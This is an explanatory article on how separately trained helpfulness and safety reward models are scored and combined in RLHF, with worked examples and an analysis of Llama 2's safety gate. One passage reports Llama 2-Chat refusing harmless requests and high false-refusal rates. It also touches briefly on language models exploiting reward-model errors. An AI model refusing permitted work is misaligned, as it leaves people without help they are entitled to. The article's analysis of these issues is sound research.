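# Setting thresholds on, and combining, separately trained reward models

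## What does a reward model's score tell you, and what does it leave open?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use these scores to train language models to produce responses that score well. Many developers train one reward model on judgments of helpfulness and another on judgments of safety, then combine the two scores into one training signal. How well this works depends on what the scores mean. Most reward models learn from comparisons between responses, which only partly determine the scores.

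### Learning from comparisons

The wider method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, in three steps that later developers have mostly kept. First, the language model learns to imitate responses that people wrote. It then produces several responses to one prompt, people pick the one they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their picks. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that its responses score higher on the reward model.

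Comparisons are popular partly because people can often compare answers more easily than they can write an expert one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). For the open chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators write a prompt, choose between two responses and mark on a four-step scale how much better their choice was. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons this way.

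To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank players from the results of their matches. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices will go to the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Training adjusts the network to lower the average, over all the comparisons, of

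loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions about people: their preferences are never circular, a single number captures those preferences, only the difference between two scores matters, and comparisons are independent, with no effects from particular annotators. Real data often violate these assumptions, but the problem with the zero, discussed next, would exist even if they all held.

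### The zero is arbitrary

Take any function of the prompt alone, c(x), and add it to every score for that prompt. Then

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

so every predicted probability, and with it the loss, stays exactly where it was.

Scores of 2 and 1 predict a 73% preference for the first response, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because the prediction depends only on the difference. The amount added, called the offset, can vary between prompts. A reward model could add 100 to the score of every response to a tax question and subtract 40 from the score of every response to a chemistry question without changing its loss on the comparisons. More data of the same kind would not determine these offsets, because the two responses in each comparison share a prompt.

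Only the differences between a reward model's scores for responses to the same prompt carry information. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another, and a negative score does not mean that a response is bad.

A trained reward model returns a definite number, say 1.7, each time it scores the same prompt and response. Only part of that number reflects the comparisons it was trained on. The rest comes from the network's starting weights, the details of its training and the way it generalises from one prompt to another, and the two parts can't be separated by looking at the output. Reward models are usually tested on how often they rank a fresh pair correctly, but this can't detect an offset shared by both responses, because the offset cancels, as it does in training. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based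 Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to preserve the right order, through some monotonic transformation of the true reward. That is a fair standard for choosing the best of several responses, but it leaves both the zero and the unit of the score open.

Developers can choose where to set zero. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work shifted the scores to average zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to pool the scores of several reward models, so they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. The penalty pulls the zero for each prompt towards the midpoint of the pair. This gives the models a common convention but adds no information about whether a response is acceptable. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, as in 35% of the safety comparisons for *Llama 2*, the midpoint lies between two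 unsafe responses.

Reward models can also be trained on labels for single responses. If annotators mark each response "good" or "bad" and the network learns to predict the mark, its score estimates the log-odds that the response is good, and a score of zero means an even chance. The offset problem comes from training on pairs, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on single-response labels do not have it.

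### Why one reward model can do without a zero

In the last step of RLHF the language model does not simply chase the highest score. Developers subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The training objective is

average score − β × KL(trained model, starting model),

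where β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the responses. It does not correct the reward model's errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues stress; it only limits how far the language model can go in exploiting them.

This objective has a known best solution. The ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

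(starting probability) × e^(r(x, y) / β).

Adding the offset c(x) gives every response to the prompt the same extra factor, e^(c(x) / β), which cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal model. A developer who uses a single reward model with this objective may therefore never notice that the score's zero point is arbitrary.

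The scale of the scores does affect the trained model. Suppose that two responses start out equally likely, their scores differ by 1, and β is 1. The ideal trained model then picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Doubling all the scores raises this to 88%. In general, multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes. With one reward model, this is a nuisance at most, because developers tune β by trial and correct for the scale in the process. But a single β cannot correct for two different scales, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

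### What one unit means

Comparisons do constrain the scale, which makes it unlike the offset. Doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities, and so it changes the loss. Turning the formula round shows what the unit is:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that an annotator prefers A. One unit multiplies the odds of A winning by e, about 2.7. The score is in units of log-odds, the same for every Bradley-Terry model, and it is tempting to conclude that any two such models already share a currency.

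Separately trained reward models score responses in the same unit, which measures how strongly annotators agree. Suppose annotators perceive a difference in value d through noise of size s, so that they prefer the better response with probability p = σ(d / s). The reward model can learn only the ratio d / s. Halving the noise doubles the score gap, even though the responses are no further apart in value. If 95% of annotators pick the answer with cleaner formatting in one pair, and only 73% catch a wrong drug dose and pick the other answer in a second pair, the score gap is 3 for the formatting and 1 for the dose. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a related model in which the network learns the noise along with the reward, and proves that preferences alone cannot determine the joint scale of the two.

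When two responses both score high, a large difference in their scores can reflect greater agreement that one beats the reference answer, but little added value. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares a response that beats a reference answer 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Their scores differ by about 2.3 units, so with β at 1, training multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10. If the reference answer was already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses.

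The training procedure also changes the score's unit. Many comparisons have only one label, and for these the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.05 at 3. A network that could memorise its data would keep widening the gaps indefinitely. Disagreement among annotators on similar pairs limits the gaps, as do regularisation (any technique that keeps a network from fitting its data too closely) and the decision when to stop training. Meta, for example, trained its reward models for a single pass over the data after finding that longer training led to over-fitting.

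Some developers change the loss itself. *Llama 2* subtracts a margin from the score gap before applying the sigmoid, and the margin is larger when annotators marked their choice as clearly better. Meta tried a small version, with a margin of 1 for "significantly better" pairs, and a large one, with a margin of 3. Under the large version, a gap of 4 on such a pair gives the same loss as a gap of 1 under the plain formula. Accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test barely changed, from 62.5% with no margin to 63.0% with the small one and 62.9% with the large one. But the scores spread towards the extremes, and more so with the larger margin. So three models that rank responses about equally well can have noticeably different units. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later preference dataset, used a scaled loss instead of the plain or margin version.

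A reward model's scores also depend on how it represents responses internally. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) found that the standard loss makes weak updates for pairs of responses with similar internal representations, even when the model ranks them wrongly. Correcting for this raised accuracy on reasoning pairs by more than 5% on average.

Helpfulness and safety models tend to differ in several of these respects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used pairwise data for both, but it built its helpfulness model on a 70-billion-parameter network with general conversation data, and its safety model on an 8-billion-parameter network with adversarial prompts and expert annotators. There is no reason to expect one unit of score from each model to represent the same amount of anything people care about.

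### Why train two models at all

A single model of overall quality would avoid the problem, but developers have two main reasons for not using one. One is that the goals conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A response that follows the request more completely is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) measured the conflict by training preference models mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness. The models did much worse than chance when tested on the other quality.

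Annotators are also more consistent when they judge one thing at a time. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank similar responses either for helpfulness and safety separately or for overall preference. Agreement between raters was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% for overall preference. Researchers who checked a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones.

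These figures also show roughly how much the unit can vary. If we assume, crudely, that all pairs are equally hard and that raters judge independently, agreement of 69.00% implies that about 81% of raters favour the better response, which corresponds to a typical score gap of 1.44. The gap is 1.31 for safety and 1.05 for the overall judgment. A smaller gap could mean that the responses were closer in quality or that the raters were less sure of the criterion, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate.

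### Three ways to join the scores

Some developers train two reward models but never need both scores for the same response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, assigns each general query to either a helpfulness set or a safety set and takes the reward from the matching model. When both scores matter for the same response, developers mostly use a weighted sum, a gate or a constraint.

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

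reward = w₁ × helpfulness score + w₂ × safety score.

With a cost model, a reward model on which higher scores mean more harm, the second term carries a minus sign.

A gate uses one model's score to decide which model supplies the reward. The developer picks a threshold t for the safety score. The reward is the safety score when that score is below t, and the helpfulness score otherwise. *Llama 2* used this type of rule.

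Constrained training maximises only helpfulness, subject to a cost limit, which is a ceiling on the average cost score. Dai and colleagues enforce this limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that rises during training while the average is over the limit and falls while it is under.

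## Which ways of combining scores depend on the zero, and which on the unit?

Comparisons do not determine a reward model's zero or give it a unit shared with other models, so a developer would like a combining rule whose result stays the same when the zeros and units change. A small example is enough to test the common rules.

Suppose a user asks a question that could be dangerous to answer, and a language model has three possible responses. Two separately trained reward models score them as follows.

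| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 4 | −3 |
| Safe partial answer | 2 | 1 |
| Refusal | −1 | 2 |

### The weighted sum

With both weights at 1, the totals are 1 for the harmful answer, 3 for the safe answer and 1 for the refusal, so the safe answer wins. Adding 5 to every safety score raises the totals to 6, 8 and 6, and the safe answer still wins by 2 points.

Stretching the scores, however, can change which response wins. Multiplying every safety score by 4 gives totals of −8, 6 and 7, so the refusal wins. Multiplying them by 0.25 instead gives totals of 3.25, 2.25 and −0.5, so the harmful answer wins. Neither change alters the safety model's ranking of the three responses.

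The safe answer wins for any multiplier between 0.5 and 3. It scores 2 units lower on helpfulness than the harmful answer and 4 units higher on safety, so it beats the harmful answer if a unit of safety is worth more than half a unit of helpfulness. The refusal scores 3 units lower on helpfulness than the safe answer and 1 unit higher on safety, so it beats the safe answer only if a unit of safety is worth more than 3 units of helpfulness. The multiplier is therefore the amount of helpfulness that one unit of safety is worth, and neither set of comparisons contains this information.

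The same holds when developers train with a KL penalty. Putting a weighted sum into the formula for the ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^((w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety) / β).

An offset in either model gives every response to the prompt the same extra factor, which cancels as it does with a single reward model. Multiplying the safety scores by k has the same effect as replacing w₂ with k × w₂. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 1, the ideal trained model gives the safe answer 79% of the time, with or without the added 5. If the safety scores are multiplied by 4, it refuses 73% of the time, and if they are multiplied by 0.25, it gives the harmful answer 72% of the time.

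The offset cancels only because the sum is linear in each score. As Wang and colleagues point out, any non-linear transformation of a reward is sensitive to the offset. If the developer caps safety scores at 3 before adding, for example, the original scores don't change because they are all below the cap. But after the shift of 5, the cap changes the safety scores from 2, 6 and 7 to 2, 3 and 3. The totals are then 6, 5 and 2, so the harmful answer wins.

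Developers still have a reason to use a non-linear combination, because a sum lets strength on one quality make up for weakness on another. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference answer 90% of the time on each of two qualities with one that beats it 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. The two responses have equal total log-odds, so training on the plain sum doesn't favour the one that does well on both. Wang and colleagues instead subtract a reference score from each score and add the log-sigmoids of the results. Gates, minimums and products can also stop a high helpfulness score from making up for a low safety score.

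### The gate

A gate with its threshold at 0 uses the safety score as the reward when that score is negative, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The harmful answer gets −3, the safe answer 2 and the refusal −1, so the safe answer wins. Adding 5 to every safety score makes them all non-negative, so all three responses get their helpfulness scores and the harmful answer wins with 4. Subtracting 3 from the original safety scores instead makes them all negative, so the harmful answer gets −6, the safe answer −2 and the refusal −1, and the refusal wins.

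Depending on its direction, an offset has turned the gate into either a pure helpfulness reward or a pure safety reward. Since offsets can differ between prompts, the same safety model could make the gate reward only helpfulness on tax questions and only safety on chemistry questions.

A developer who knows the offset can sort the responses correctly by moving the threshold by the same amount, but this doesn't fix the rewards. If every safety score rises by 6 and the developer raises the threshold to 6, the gate again catches only the harmful answer. But the reward for that answer is now 3, its shifted safety score, which is higher than the safe answer's reward, still its helpfulness score of 2. To avoid this, the developer has to subtract the threshold from the safety score before using it as the reward.

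The helpfulness model's zero matters too. If we keep the original safety scores but subtract 6 from every helpfulness score, the harmful answer still gets −3, because the gate uses its safety score, but the safe answer gets −4 and the refusal −7. The harmful answer now scores highest, even though the gate classes it as unsafe and the other two as safe.

Rescaling a score does less damage when the threshold is 0, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so the gate catches the same responses. Their rank against the others can still change. With safety multiplied by 0.25, the harmful answer gets −0.75 and the refusal −1. The safe answer still scores highest, but on a prompt where the language model can only comply or refuse, training would now favour complying. With any other threshold, rescaling also changes which responses the gate catches, unless the developer rescales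 the threshold too.

### The minimum and the product

Taking the lower of the two scores depends on where their zeros are set, even though it looks more cautious than adding them. In the example, the minimums are −3, 1 and −1, so the safe answer wins. Adding 6 to every safety score makes those scores 3, 7 and 8 and the minimums 3, 2 and −1, so the harmful answer wins. The safe answer wins only when the offset added to the safety scores is between −2 and 5. Above that range the harmful answer wins, and below it the refusal does. Once the offset passes 7, the minimum is the helpfulness score for all three responses, and below −3 it is the safety score.

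Changing the scale can also change which answer wins under the minimum, though not with the original numbers. After the safety scores are shifted by 5, the harmful and safe answers tie at 2. Doubling the shifted safety scores makes the harmful answer win by 4 to 2, and halving them makes the safe answer win by 2 to 1.

Eisenstein and colleagues had this problem when they combined five reward models trained on the same task. If the models have different offsets, they write, "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless". An average across the models would have been unaffected. They also tried subtracting the standard deviation across models from the average, to lower the score when models disagree. This too depends on the offsets, because two models with different zeros seem to disagree even when they would make identical predictions. Even with their penalty, which gives the models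 a common convention for the zero, they found the minimum worse than the other ways of combining scores.

Multiplying the two scores instead gives −12, 2 and −2, so the safe answer ranks first. Rescaling the safety scores by any positive number multiplies all three products by that number, so the ranking stays the same. In training with a KL penalty, this has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Using the logarithm of the product as the reward avoids this effect, because rescaling then adds the same constant to every response's reward and the constant cancels. But the logarithm requires both scores to be positive, which depends on where their zeros are set.

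Shifting one model's scores can change which response has the highest product. Adding 10 to the safety scores makes the products 28, 22 and −12, so the harmful answer wins. Subtracting 3 instead makes them −24, −4 and 1. The refusal then wins because its two negative scores multiply to a positive. A product makes sense only when zero is a meaningful floor on both scales and the responses worth considering lie above it.

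*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train one language model for groups of people who disagree. It learns a separate reward for each group, then combines the rewards using a sum (the utilitarian rule), a product (Nash) or a minimum (egalitarian). In its motivating example, half the population gives three options rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. All three options have the same sum, but the middle one has the highest product and the highest minimum, so the Nash and egalitarian rules select it as a compromise and the utilitarian rule can't.

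The option selected in this example depends on the zero and unit of each group's rewards. If the second group's rewards were all 1 higher, at 1, 1½ and 2, they would fit that group's comparisons equally well. But the products would then be 1, ¾ and 0 and the minimums 1, ½ and 0, so both rules would select the first option, the second group's least favourite. If the second group's original rewards were doubled instead, the product and the minimum would still select the middle option, but the sum would select the third. Zhong and colleagues describe the choice of rule as a normative decision, separate from the statistical problem of learning the rewards. In practice the two are linked, because the rule determines which features of the learned scores have to be right.

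### A limit on average cost

Constrained training uses costs, which here are the safety scores with their signs reversed. The harmful answer has a cost of 3, the safe answer −1 and the refusal −2. The cost limit is 0, and this example omits the KL penalty to keep the arithmetic simple. The most helpful behaviour within the limit gives the harmful answer 25% of the time and the safe answer 75% of the time, for an average cost of 0 and an average helpfulness of 2.5.

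An offset in the cost model moves the limit. If every cost for prompt x rises by c(x), the average cost rises by the average of c(x) over the prompts. The language model doesn't choose its prompts, so this average, call it C, is the same however it responds. The condition

average cost + C ≤ limit

is the same as

average cost ≤ limit − C.

So the constraint depends only on the average offset, whereas a gate depends on the offset for each prompt. But changing the average can still change how the language model responds. Adding 5 to the safety scores makes the costs −2, −6 and −7, and the language model can give the harmful answer every time without exceeding the limit. Subtracting 3 instead makes the costs 6, 2 and 1, so no behaviour meets the limit. The Lagrange multiplier then keeps rising and pushes the language model towards the refusal, which has the lowest cost.

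Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive the solution when there is also a KL penalty. Written with costs, each response gets a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^((helpfulness − λ × cost) / β),

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier at its best value. This is a weighted sum in which the constraint has set the weight. The offset cancels inside the formula, just as it does in an ordinary weighted sum, but it has already influenced the answer through λ.

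The multiplier can also compensate for a change of scale. In the example, λ settles at 0.5, where the harmful and safe answers have equal combined rewards. If the developer multiplies all the costs by 4, λ settles at 0.125, so λ × cost is unchanged. The ideal solution has the same behaviour, but training may reach it differently, because a multiplier updated in proportion to the excess cost changes faster when the costs are larger.

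This depends on the limit being 0. With the original costs and a limit of 1, the best behaviour is to give the harmful answer 50% of the time. Multiplying the costs by 4 while keeping the limit at 1 lowers that share to 31%. Multiplying them by 0.25 raises it to 100%, because the harmful answer's cost is then 0.75, which is below the limit. Changing the limit to 4 or 0.25 to match would restore the 50%. A limit other than 0 is measured in the cost model's units, so its meaning changes when a developer copies it to a project whose cost model uses different units.

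The table compares the rules. In the row for average cost, the cost is the safety score with its sign reversed.

| Rule | Add a constant to helpfulness | Add a constant to safety | Multiply safety by a positive constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No effect | No effect | Same as multiplying the safety weight |
| Gate | Can change the choice | Can change the choice, even if the threshold moves too | Catches the same responses if the threshold is 0 or rescaled too, but can change how they rank against the rest |
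| Minimum | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Product | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | Same ranking; with a KL penalty, same as dividing β |
| Limit on average cost | No effect | Moves the limit | No effect if the limit is 0 or rescaled too |

### Comparing units and comparing levels

Economists and philosophers faced the same problem when they asked how to combine the welfare of different people. Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice used only each person's ranking of the options. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended it to numerical measures of welfare. He asked which changes to the numbers preserve their information, and required a rule for combining them to give the same answer before and after any such change. The same approach applies to reward models if we treat each model as a person and each response as an option.

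The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes several comparisons that the numbers might support:

- A unit comparison relates one person's gain to another's: moving from y to x helps Ann twice as much as it hurts Ben. It survives when each person's numbers shift by a different amount, provided that everyone's are multiplied by the same constant.
- A level comparison relates one person's position to another's: Ann under x is at least as well off as Ben under y. It survives any stretching or shifting that preserves order, as long as everyone's numbers undergo the same change.
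- A zero comparison only asks whether a person is above or below zero. Each person's numbers can be stretched separately, so long as zero stays where it is.

Adding scores requires their units to be comparable, while taking the minimum requires comparable levels. A head-count ranks options by how many people fall below zero, like a poverty rate, so it requires only comparable zeros. The sorting step of a gate also requires only comparable zeros, but its second step ranks a safety score against a helpfulness score, which requires comparable levels too.

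Two separately trained reward models support none of these comparisons across models, only comparisons of differences within each model. Sen proved that, with at least three options, no rule limited to that information can do all of the following: handle every possible set of scores, produce a complete and consistent ranking, put x above y whenever everyone does, rank x and y using only their scores, and avoid simply following one person. A workable rule therefore needs information that the two sets of comparisons don't contain, which in a weighted sum is the weight.

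Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes how each kind of comparison narrows the choice of rule. If only units are comparable, the rules that meet the conditions are weighted sums, and treating everyone alike makes the weights equal. If only levels are comparable, each option's value has to be the welfare of one particular person under that option. If the rule must also treat people alike and give the worse-off at least as much say as the better-off, it has to maximise the minimum welfare. The first result is a reason to use a weighted sum when zeros are arbitrary and a developer can compare only gains.

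*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proves that a set of utilities is comparable exactly when they can all be expressed in a common unit, in which case a planner who meets Arrow-style conditions maximises their sum. It also finds that welfare measures in money, calculated at the same reference prices for everyone, can fail this test. Similarly, the log-odds unit that Bradley-Terry models share does not make them comparable in this sense, because it measures agreement among annotators.

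One way around Sen's result is to drop the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on their own scores. Roberts gives the Borda count as an example. Each person's worst option gets 0 points, the next gets 1, and so on, and the points are added up. The three responses get 2, 1 and 0 points for helpfulness and 0, 1 and 2 for safety, so they tie. Suppose a fourth response has helpfulness 3 and safety −4, which is worse than the harmful answer on both counts. Including it makes the harmful answer win, with 4 points against 3 each for the safe answer and the refusal. Any method that takes its units from the other responses in a batch can have a similar problem.

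Sen also studied a less drastic approach, for cases where people can compare gains only roughly. His example was the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than everyone else's combined loss, even if nobody could put a number on either. Roberts describes a method that limits the ratio between people's units to a range and ranks x above y only if the sum favours x throughout that range. In the three-response example, a developer who was sure only that the right multiplier for safety lay between 0.6 and 2.5 could still conclude that the safe answer was best. If the range ran from 0.25 to 4, there would be no overall winner until the developer learned more about the right multiplier.

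Even with full comparability of both units and levels, a developer could not tell from the scores alone whether a response is acceptable. Roberts notes that adding the same constant to everyone's welfare leaves all comparisons of levels and gains unchanged, so these comparisons cannot distinguish a society in abject poverty from a very rich one. If two reward models shared both a zero and a unit, a developer could use the minimum to reliably find the response whose lower score is highest, but that response could still be unsafe. A safety threshold also needs a fixed outside point, which Roberts calls an independent norm.

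### MaxMin-RLHF, a rule that needs comparable levels

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used the egalitarian rule to train language models because they were concerned that a single reward model trained on everyone's preferences follows the majority. In one test, they trained such a model on simulated preferences from two groups. It predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were the same size, but with only 42% accuracy, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large.

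Their method first sorts people into groups. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models makes that person's choices most likely, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. Then, at each step of training the language model, it calculates every group's average reward and updates the language model to raise the lowest one, with a KL penalty.

An offset can affect the training, which compares the groups' average scores to find the lowest, but not the sorting, which uses only differences between the scores of paired responses. If one group's reward model scored everything 10 points higher, that group might never have the lowest average, and every update would then optimize the other group's reward. The published algorithms don't align the zeros or the units of the reward models.

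The rule takes the minimum of average scores rather than of a single response's scores, but it fails in a similar way. If we treat helpfulness and safety in the example as two groups and again leave out the KL penalty, the best behaviour is to give the safe answer 75% of the time and refuse the other 25%, which makes both averages 1.25. If we add 6 to every safety score, the best behaviour is to give the harmful answer 83% of the time and the safe answer the rest of the time.

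*MPO* (2025) shows that the max-min rule generalises the weighted sum, with the optimisation choosing the weights that make the total as low as possible. With fixed weights, the offset in the example would have cancelled. Here it changes the weights from ¼ on helpfulness and ¾ on safety to ⅔ and ⅓, just as an offset in a cost model changes the Lagrange multiplier.

The method nevertheless worked well in the experiments. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-7B, for three pairs of groups, using GPT-4 to simulate the people and judge the results. On one pair, the max-min model's responses beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A model trained on a single reward, from data in which the first group was ten times as large as the second, won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. The pattern was the same for the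 other two pairs.

These results show that keeping groups separate can protect a minority, but they are a weak test of whether differences in the zeros matter. The two reward models in each pair learned from equal numbers of people, by the same procedure and on the same kind of task, so their scores may well have been at similar levels. Helpfulness and safety models usually have less in common, so a developer who took the minimum of their scores would have much less reason to expect the levels to match.

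## What did Llama 2's safety threshold measure?

Meta used a gate to train Llama 2-Chat, which it released in 2023. It published the threshold, the threshold's error rates and several experiments on the reward models behind it, so readers can check which of the problems with gates arose in practice.

### The reward rule

Meta started both reward models from checkpoints of the chat model and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data. It trained the safety model mostly on safety comparisons but mixed in 10% helpfulness data, which especially helped the model rank two safe responses.

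Meta also tagged the prompts that might draw an unsafe response. During reinforcement learning, it calculated the reward for each response in three steps:

1. Score the response with both models, using a sigmoid to put each score between 0 and 1.
2. If the prompt is tagged, or the safety score is below 0.15, keep the safety score. Otherwise keep the helpfulness score.
3. Undo the sigmoid with its inverse, the logit function log(p / (1 − p)), and whiten the result. Whitening here is standardisation: subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

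Meta then subtracted the KL penalty from this reward. According to *Llama 2*, whitening made training more stable and balanced the reward against the penalty. Meta ran this kind of training for only 200 to 400 steps, and only for the last version of the model. For earlier versions it used rejection sampling, generating several responses to a prompt and fine-tuning on the one that scored highest.

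The threshold affects only untagged prompts. On a tagged prompt, the reward is the safety score however safe the response is, so an unnecessary refusal isn't penalized for being unhelpful. This may have contributed to the model's best-known flaw, refusing harmless requests. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a 2023 newsletter commentary, describes users who were refused when they asked how to make spicy mayonnaise or kill a computer process. It attributes the problem mainly to too much reinforcement learning, but also notes that the two reward models sometimes disagree strongly and that Meta's way of combining them "clearly needs a bit of work".

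Meta measured a false refusal rate of about 0.05% on ordinary prompts, but the rate reached 27% on a set of 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. The experiment varied the amount of safety data in fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it how much the reward rule contributed.

### What 0.15 caught

On Meta's safety test set, the threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. Of the responses that scored below 0.15, 89% were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below 0.15. The other 45% scored 0.15 or higher, so on an untagged prompt they would have received their helpfulness scores.

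Suppose the test set has the same mix of labels as the full safety dataset, in which both responses are safe in 47% of pairs, both are unsafe in 35%, and only one is safe in 18%. Then 440 of every 1,000 responses are unsafe. The threshold flags 242 of them and misses 198, and it wrongly flags about 30 of the 560 safe responses.

A threshold this low gives few false alarms and many misses, which is defensible when tags already cover the prompts that look risky. But the test set is a poor guide to how the threshold performs on untagged prompts, which is where it applies. Annotators wrote the safety prompts to provoke unsafe responses, and Meta would tag those prompts. Unsafe responses are presumably much rarer on untagged prompts. If 1% of responses there were unsafe, and the threshold flagged safe and unsafe responses at the same rates as on the test set, only about 9% of the flagged responses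 would be unsafe.

The true figure could be much higher or lower. The safety model's offset may differ between adversarial and ordinary prompts. If it does, a score of 0.15 would indicate different levels of safety on the two kinds of prompt.

### Labels that partly fixed the zero

Meta's annotators labelled responses as safe or unsafe as well as comparing them, and Meta added a second term (an auxiliary loss) to the safety model's loss to teach it the difference. If the model had learned from comparisons alone, the 0.15 threshold would have been arbitrary. Meta did not publish the formula for the added term. The usual choice would be a logistic loss on each label, which pushes safe responses above 0.5 and unsafe ones below it, and so helps to fix the zero point of the raw score. The cost model in Safe RLHF has a similar term.

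Meta compared safety models trained with and without the auxiliary loss:

| Result on the safety test set | Without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 | 73.0% | 90.4% |
| Ranking accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Ranking accuracy, one safe and one unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Ranking accuracy, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Ranking accuracy, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |

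Recall rose by 17 points, while ranking accuracy rose by less than one. One reason is that shifting both responses' scores equally before the sigmoid doesn't affect ranking accuracy. Suppose a safe response scores 0.90 and an unsafe one 0.60. Subtracting 1 from both scores before the sigmoid changes them to 0.77 and 0.36. The ranking is still correct, but the unsafe response now falls below a threshold of 0.5.

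Ranking accuracy also depends on the mix of pairs, and only 18% of them contain one safe and one unsafe response. A model that separated safe from unsafe responses perfectly, but could only guess which of two safe or two unsafe responses was better, would be ideal for a gate. Its ranking accuracy would be about 59%, lower than that of the model without the auxiliary loss, so a developer who chose between safety models by ranking accuracy would reject it.

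The rise in recall doesn't prove that the classifier improved, though, because lowering every score would also raise recall while flagging more safe responses as unsafe, and Meta gave no precision for the 0.5 threshold. The small gain on mixed pairs suggests that the auxiliary loss mostly changed the level of the scores. Moving the threshold for all prompts would have had the same effect if the loss lowered every score by the same amount, but not if it corrected offsets that differed between prompts.

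There is some evidence that the labels tied the safety scores to people's judgments. If a score were the probability that people call a response safe, every response scoring below 0.15 would have at least an 85% chance of being called unsafe. The measured precision of 89% is consistent with this, at least for adversarial prompts.

If the two recall figures describe the same model, about 35% of unsafe responses scored between 0.15 and 0.5, so a higher threshold would have caught many of them, with an unknown number of extra false alarms.

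### The jump at the threshold

The safety labels did not set the zero point of the helpfulness model's scores, but the gate puts scores from both models on one scale. Combining them this way can reward the wrong response even when the safety scores are accurate.

Suppose Meta failed to tag a risky prompt, and the language model produces two responses. The first has a safety score of 0.14, which is below the threshold, so its reward before whitening is logit(0.14) = −1.82. The second has a safety score of 0.16, which is above the threshold, so its reward comes from its helpfulness score of 0.05 and is logit(0.05) = −2.94. The less safe response gets the higher reward, and if the second response's safety score dropped to 0.14, its reward would rise by about 1.1.

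Raising the second response's safety score to 0.99 would leave its reward at −2.94, because the safety score no longer counts once a response passes the gate. A response that passes gets a lower reward than one that fails whenever the passing response's helpfulness score is below the failing response's safety score. This can only happen when the helpfulness score is below 0.15, but blunt refusals of borderline requests are likely to score that low. Meta's plots of the two scores on the safety test set include safe responses that score high on safety and low on helpfulness.

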